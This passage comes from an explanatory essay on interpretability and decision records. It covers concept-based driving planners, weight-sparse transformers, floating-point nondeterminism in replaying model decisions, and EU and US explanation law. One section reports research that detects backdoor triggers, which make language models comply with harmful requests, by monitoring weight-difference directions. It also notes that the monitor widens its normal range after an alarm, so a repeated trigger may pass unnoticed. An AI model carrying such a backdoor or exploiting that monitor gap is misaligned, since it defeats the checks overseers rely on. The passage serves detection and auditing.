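3. The final part of the planner uses the concepts to decide what the car should do next.
4. A screen shows the driver the concepts while the car carries out the chosen action.

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes and also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that driving performance differed by less than 1%.

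They then installed it in a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver at the wheel. MIT News reports that the tests took place on a private track, while Tomov also mentions public roads around Las Vegas. In one case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle" when there was none. In another case, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had detected the cyclist. The concepts showed that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. It had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked. The driver then became more cautious around the cyclist.

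The cyclist case is a good argument for looking inside a system. The car's behaviour alone suggested that the planner was safe, and the driver's mistaken belief could have been dangerous if the emergency system had failed. But a few incidents with a safety driver can't show how often the screen would mislead.

Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful because the planner acts only on the concepts. This guarantees that the concept values influence the decision, but not that they represent the concepts they are labelled with. CW-Net learned to imitate a planner that had no such concepts, so its values may carry extra information that helps with the imitation. A shuffling test could help show whether they do.

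The screen shows drivers CW-Net's concept values, which are activations, not weights. These values can indicate that the car is responding to a stopped vehicle, but not how much weight the network gives a stopped vehicle relative to a cyclist.

### Transformers with few weights

A fixed list of concepts can't cover the many kinds of input a language model receives. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the weights readable by removing most of them. They trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so a neuron with 2,000 possible inputs would have about two.

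The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. When the researchers removed a circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on its task fell severely.

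The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough to describe in full. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough. This suggests that the circuit will fail on long lists, because the average falls as tokens are added. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2 and the correct answer, but two among 40 would give 0.05 and the wrong one. When Gao and colleagues gave the full model long nested lists, it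 made the predicted mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. With the total size fixed, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the model less capable. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists this limit. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a frontier model, but they hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3. They have also begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones and translating between the two models' activations.

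A small circuit can also be an inaccurate description of the model that contains it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, then used the same search to look for a circuit that performs an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit with over 95% accuracy and about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

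In another test, a model had to pick "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Every example used to search for circuits had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. But the search often returned a circuit that did, and that failed on nearly all same-gender sentences. Drori attributes this to the search, not the sparse training. Drori also set removed parts to zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

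Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task and studied one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

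recovery = 1 - (loss with the weight restored there - original loss) / (loss without the weight - original loss)

A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, if restoring the weight where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and if restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rules passed reliably on new text.

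| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of short stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

One weight in the Python model, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine incoming weights, with separate rules for numbers of one, two and three digits. Sparse training helps, but even in the best model 85% of the surviving weights had no reliable rule. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so richer rules might cover more weights. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it does, so they don't yet show what the network prioritizes.

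### Whether people can use readable weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better decisions with a model whose weights are few and clearly labelled. In four experiments, 3,800 participants recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups were shown a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the four groups with a model saw the same predictions, so any difference among those four groups came from how the model was presented. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction,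 and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people using it.

The final two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, over a million dollars in total, and so predicted far too high a price. Participants who could see the coefficients had the information to spot the error, yet they corrected the prediction less than those who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, gave the same results.

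The later experiments suggest that information overload was the cause. When participants estimated every price before seeing the model, those with visible coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. When participants were told on screen that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of visible coefficients nearly disappeared. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients also did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

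The participants were members of the public working for a small flat fee, and the mistakes involved only two unusual apartments. An engineer with hours to inspect one model might do better. The results are still a problem for Rudin, who argues for interpretable models partly because they make errors easier to find. These models were very simple, and participants missed an error even though its cause was on the screen.

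CW-Net's developers also ran online studies using situations recorded on Las Vegas roads. According to MIT News, the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. The apartment experiments likewise found that people who could see inside a simple model predicted its output better, but this did not lead them to make better decisions. For a car, the decision that matters is when to take over, so an experiment would have to measure whether drivers with the screen intervene sooner when the planner is wrong, without intervening more often when it is right.

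## What a stored record of weights can prove

An investigator looking into a crash or a refused loan depends on the records kept at the time. The model's weights are the core of such a record, but they can't reproduce a decision by themselves, and the laws on AI records and explanations mostly require other things.

### What to store

To repeat a decision, an investigator needs:

- the weights, or a code that identifies the stored file
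- the program that applies them
- the preprocessing code, which turns raw data into input features
- the input
- the random seed, if the system makes random choices
- the numerical set-up, meaning the number format, the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the computer processed together

The original output belongs in the record too, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the replay succeeded.

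It is easy to forget to record the preprocessing. The lender's formula from earlier, 10 + 0.001·(income in euros) - 2·(missed payments), gives a score of 41 to an applicant who earns €41,000 and has missed five payments. If someone later changes the preprocessing to supply income in thousands of euros, a replay with the same weights gives the same applicant 0.041. For a language model, the input includes the user's question, the operator's instructions and any documents the system retrieved.

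A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A company can afford to store one copy, but attaching a copy to each of 10,000 decisions a day would take 20 petabytes a day. Each entry in a decision log therefore refers to the model version used, and the company stores one copy of each version elsewhere. With a new version every week, these copies would add 104 terabytes a year.

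A good reference is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a fixed procedure computes from the file. SHA-256, a common procedure, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives an unrelated hash, and the procedure is designed so that constructing a different file with the same hash is infeasible. But nobody can recover the weights from the hash, so if the company deletes the file, the log entry can no longer support a replay.

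A matching hash shows that a weights file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, provided that nobody could alter the log afterwards. A company could make this credible by depositing its hashes with a regulator. The hash identifies the file rather than the function the network computes, so rescaling one of the braking network's hidden units changes the hash even though every output stays the same. A matching hash also doesn't prove that the company used this file for the decision, because it could have logged one version and run another. The best evidence that it used the logged version is a replay that produces the recorded output.

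### Why identical weights can give different outputs

Replaying the braking network at (1, 0.5) always gives exactly 2, because a computer can represent all the numbers involved without rounding. Calculations in large networks usually require rounding, because computers keep a limited number of binary digits. The computer rounds after each step, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total.

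Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to about 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds to 1.

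Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large networks, split long sums among many parallel units. The split can depend on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the work, and how many requests they process together (the batch size). A different split changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding.

These differences matter most when a language model's top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model therefore output a different word, and all the text after it could differ too.

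Yuan and colleagues measured the effect with four models on 12 set-ups, which were every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable token, so there was no deliberate randomness. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy across the set-ups on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. FP16 is another 16-bit format, and FP32 uses 32 bits. The first two models write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

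| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The largest figure, 9.15 points, is partly due to the small size of the test. The competition has only 30 problems, so that is a difference of fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by 1.04 points. But many individual answers can change even when accuracy stays similar. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the reasoning models' answers diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens. Average accuracy therefore doesn't tell an investigator replaying one decision whether that particular answer will change.

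Yuan and colleagues recommend storing weights in 16 bits but doing all calculations in FP32. This makes new decisions much easier to repeat, although small variations remained on some tests. It doesn't help reproduce a past decision that the system made in BF16, because the more precise calculation may give a different result when two options have nearly equal scores.

Recording the random seed doesn't solve the problem either. A seed fixes the random numbers a system uses to choose among tokens, but it has no effect on rounding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. The paper also describes an argument from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that individual calculations are often repeatable for a fixed batch, but that the batch varies. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company attributes most of the variation to changes in server load, which alter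 the batch size. An online model's answer can therefore depend on how many other people sent requests at the same moment, and a customer's own log can't contain that information.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that this makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower and that results still differ between GPU designs. The paper's own system, ReproFuse, restricts all arithmetic to one standard operation to get identical results on different designs. An investigator may need this to replay a decision years later, when the original hardware may no longer be available. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that changing the driver, library or software framework can alter results, so a record should name their versions.

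When an exact replay is impossible, an auditor can feed the recorded response back into the network and check how probable each recorded token was. A single close choice then can't change the rest of the comparison. The auditor still has to allow for rounding, which in the "know" and "have" example means accepting a difference of about three percentage points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions research that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has replaced a model with a cheaper or less precise version. Such a test needs more comparisons when the original model's outputs vary more from run to run.

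### Asking what would have happened

Someone who can replay a record can also change the input and run the same version again. Suppose the lender approves scores of 45 or more, so it refuses the applicant who scored 41. Rerunning the formula with three missed payments instead of five gives 45, and so does raising the income to €45,000, so either change would have led to approval. Finding this out requires no importance score, and the result describes the version that made the decision, not one that the lender has retrained since.

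An investigator can also compute gradients, Shapley values or activations after the decision, since the weights and the input determine them. This is a good reason to prefer a replayable record to a log of importance scores, which fixes one method and one baseline in advance.

### Comparing stored versions

If a company keeps old versions of a network, an auditor can subtract one version's weights from another's to find what changed. Suppose engineers retrain the braking network and the weight from closeness to h2 changes from -1 to 0. Subtracting the old first-layer weights from the new ones gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), where the only nonzero entry marks the changed weight. Running both versions on the input (1, 0.5) shows that the output falls from 2 to 0.5.

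This works only if training started from the earlier weights. If a new network trained from scratch learned the same two hidden units in the opposite order, the difference in weights would have the rows (-2, -2) and (2, 2), even though both networks give the same output for every input.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, does start from the earlier weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use this to look for behaviours that fine-tuning has added, without seeing the data. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and split each difference into simple parts, ordered by size:

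ΔW = W_new - W_old = Σ σ_i·u_i·v_iᵀ

As in VPD, each part pairs an incoming pattern, v_i, with an output pattern, u_i, and has a strength, σ_i. But this split, the singular value decomposition, is a standard calculation that needs no training. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest parts from each of two matrices per layer and monitor how closely the model's activations line up with each u_i. They record the range of this alignment on ordinary conversations and flag any input whose alignment falls outside it.

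Some of the tested models had backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In nine set-ups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the responses in which the trigger was present, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. Other researchers had trained three more of the models to forget certain subjects, such as Harry Potter. The method detected 36.21% to 95.42% of the questions about those subjects, so it is less dependable for broad changes than for a specific trigger.

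In one comparison, a standard analysis of activations separated prompts with a trigger from those without when it had 313 triggered examples, but failed when it had only ten. A direction taken from the weight difference separated them clearly. Weights can therefore help an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor, who probably has no triggered examples, because they contain traces of the training that produced it.

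False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more inputs. If harmless inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the latest of n inputs sets a new maximum or minimum for one direction is 2/n. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The true rate can be much lower, because one unusual input may set records for several directions at once.

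After the monitor flags an input, it widens the normal range to include that input. A second use of the same trigger may then pass unnoticed, so someone must investigate the first alarm.

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to the public models OLMo, Llama and Qwen. They found signs of fine-tuning on mathematical problems, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and they confirmed some of their findings in OLMo's published training data. They needed the earlier version of each model to do this. When they analysed only a fine-tuned model's weights, detection ranged from perfect for some models to near random for others, which is a strong reason to keep old versions.

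### What the record leaves unexplained

Suppose a car running the braking network hits a pedestrian, and the record shows an input of (-1, 0.5) and an output of 0. A replay confirms the output. Rerunning the network with a sensor confidence of 1 gives an output of 2, so the car would have braked at that confidence.

Investigators cannot tell from the record whether the sensor really was unreliable, which requires evidence from the road. They also cannot tell why training produced a network that ignores pedestrians when confidence is low without the training data and settings, and perhaps earlier versions of the network. Comparing versions can reveal when the behaviour appeared, but not whether anyone intended it. To find out whether the manufacturer knew about the behaviour and accepted it, investigators need to examine its documents and question its staff.

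### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and some AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. A car's braking network would mostly fall outside the articles below, because the EU regulates vehicles through separate legislation.

| Article | Who receives the information | What the article requires | Applies from |
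|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Those who monitor the system | Automatic logs of events | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 13 | The organisation using the system | Instructions, and enough transparency to interpret the output | The same dates |
| 86 | The person affected | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

Article 12 requires logs, but it does not require them to include weights. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*,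 a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not specify what other systems should record, and suggests recording identifiers for datasets and training runs. A hash of the weights would serve a similar purpose by showing when one version replaced another.

According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Someone who challenges a decision a year later may find that the log no longer exists. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

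Article 13 concerns the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. According to RGPD's *Article 13* page, the system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A bank that bought a scoring network would need to know what a score of 0.794 means and when not to rely on it. The supplier could explain both without handing over any weights.

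The logging and transparency rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. It came into force on 27 July. The adopted text from the Council of the European Union (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not yet in place. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

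Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to RGPD's *Article 86* page, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. A log of the network's calculations would not be enough, because it wouldn't show whether a human reviewed the score or just accepted it.

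The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which still applies from 2 August 2026. But the article covers high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before then.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions with significant effects. In the leading case, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy.

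The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. The score it sent her also indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

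The Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, held in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because most people could not understand it. A file containing billions of weights would be even harder to understand, so it would not meet the standard either.

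As an alternative, the court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A replayable record can be used to answer this "what if" question. The ruling also covers the contradiction between CK's good score and the refusal. If the company's actual assessment differed from the one it sent her, she has a right to an explanation of the difference.

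The formula may still matter to the case. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling rejects an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

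In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses a credit application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Telling the applicant only that their score was too low isn't enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published two circulars about how this applies to algorithms. In Circular 2022-03, it stated that lenders using complex models must still give specific reasons and can't use a model's opacity as an excuse. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from the bureau's sample form if it wasn't the real one.

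CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's description of the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), points out that the notice does not dispute the documents' conclusions. Withdrawing guidance also doesn't change the statute or the regulation, so lenders still have to give specific reasons, whatever model they use.

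The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of finding those reasons, and the choice is a choice of baseline. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. Another compares the applicant with those who only just passed. The average applicant in the earlier example earns €40,000 and has missed one payment. Suppose those who just reach the pass mark of 45 earn €44,000 and have missed 4.5 payments on average. For the refused applicant, the two comparisons give:

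| Comparison | Income | Missed payments | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +1 | -8 | Missed payments |
| Applicants who just passed | -3 | -1 | Income |

Both answers follow from the same formula and the same application. A record of the weights isn't enough to determine which reason to give, so the lender should also record the comparison it used. Retraining a network may also change the ranking of correlated inputs, so the lender must take the reasons from the version it used to refuse the applicant.

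### Records for auditors and reasons for applicants

The Vienna expert's list is useful to an auditor, who may spend weeks on a system and examine thousands of decisions. A formula, the values it used and a year of scores would show whether the company applied the same rule to everyone. A refused applicant needs a few facts that they can understand, check and dispute. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, applies this test to the AI Act, arguing that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. Keeping an explanation short doesn't ensure this, since people in the apartment experiments overlooked an error in a model with only two features.

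The detailed record still helps the applicant, because someone else can use it to check the reasons. If the lender says that three missed payments instead of five would have been enough, an auditor can rerun the stored version and confirm the score of 45. In CK's case, the authority could have rerun the assessment, without showing her the formula, to check whether the "equal weighting" score was the one that led to the refusal.

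A replay can also reveal that the stated reason for a decision is incomplete. Suppose a lender's language model approves a loan application at a batch size of 8 but refuses it at 32. The applicant's missed payments may have made the decision close, but the outcome depended on the batch size, which varies with how many other people are using the server. An auditor can find such cases by replaying each refusal at several batch sizes, and the lender could then have a person decide them.
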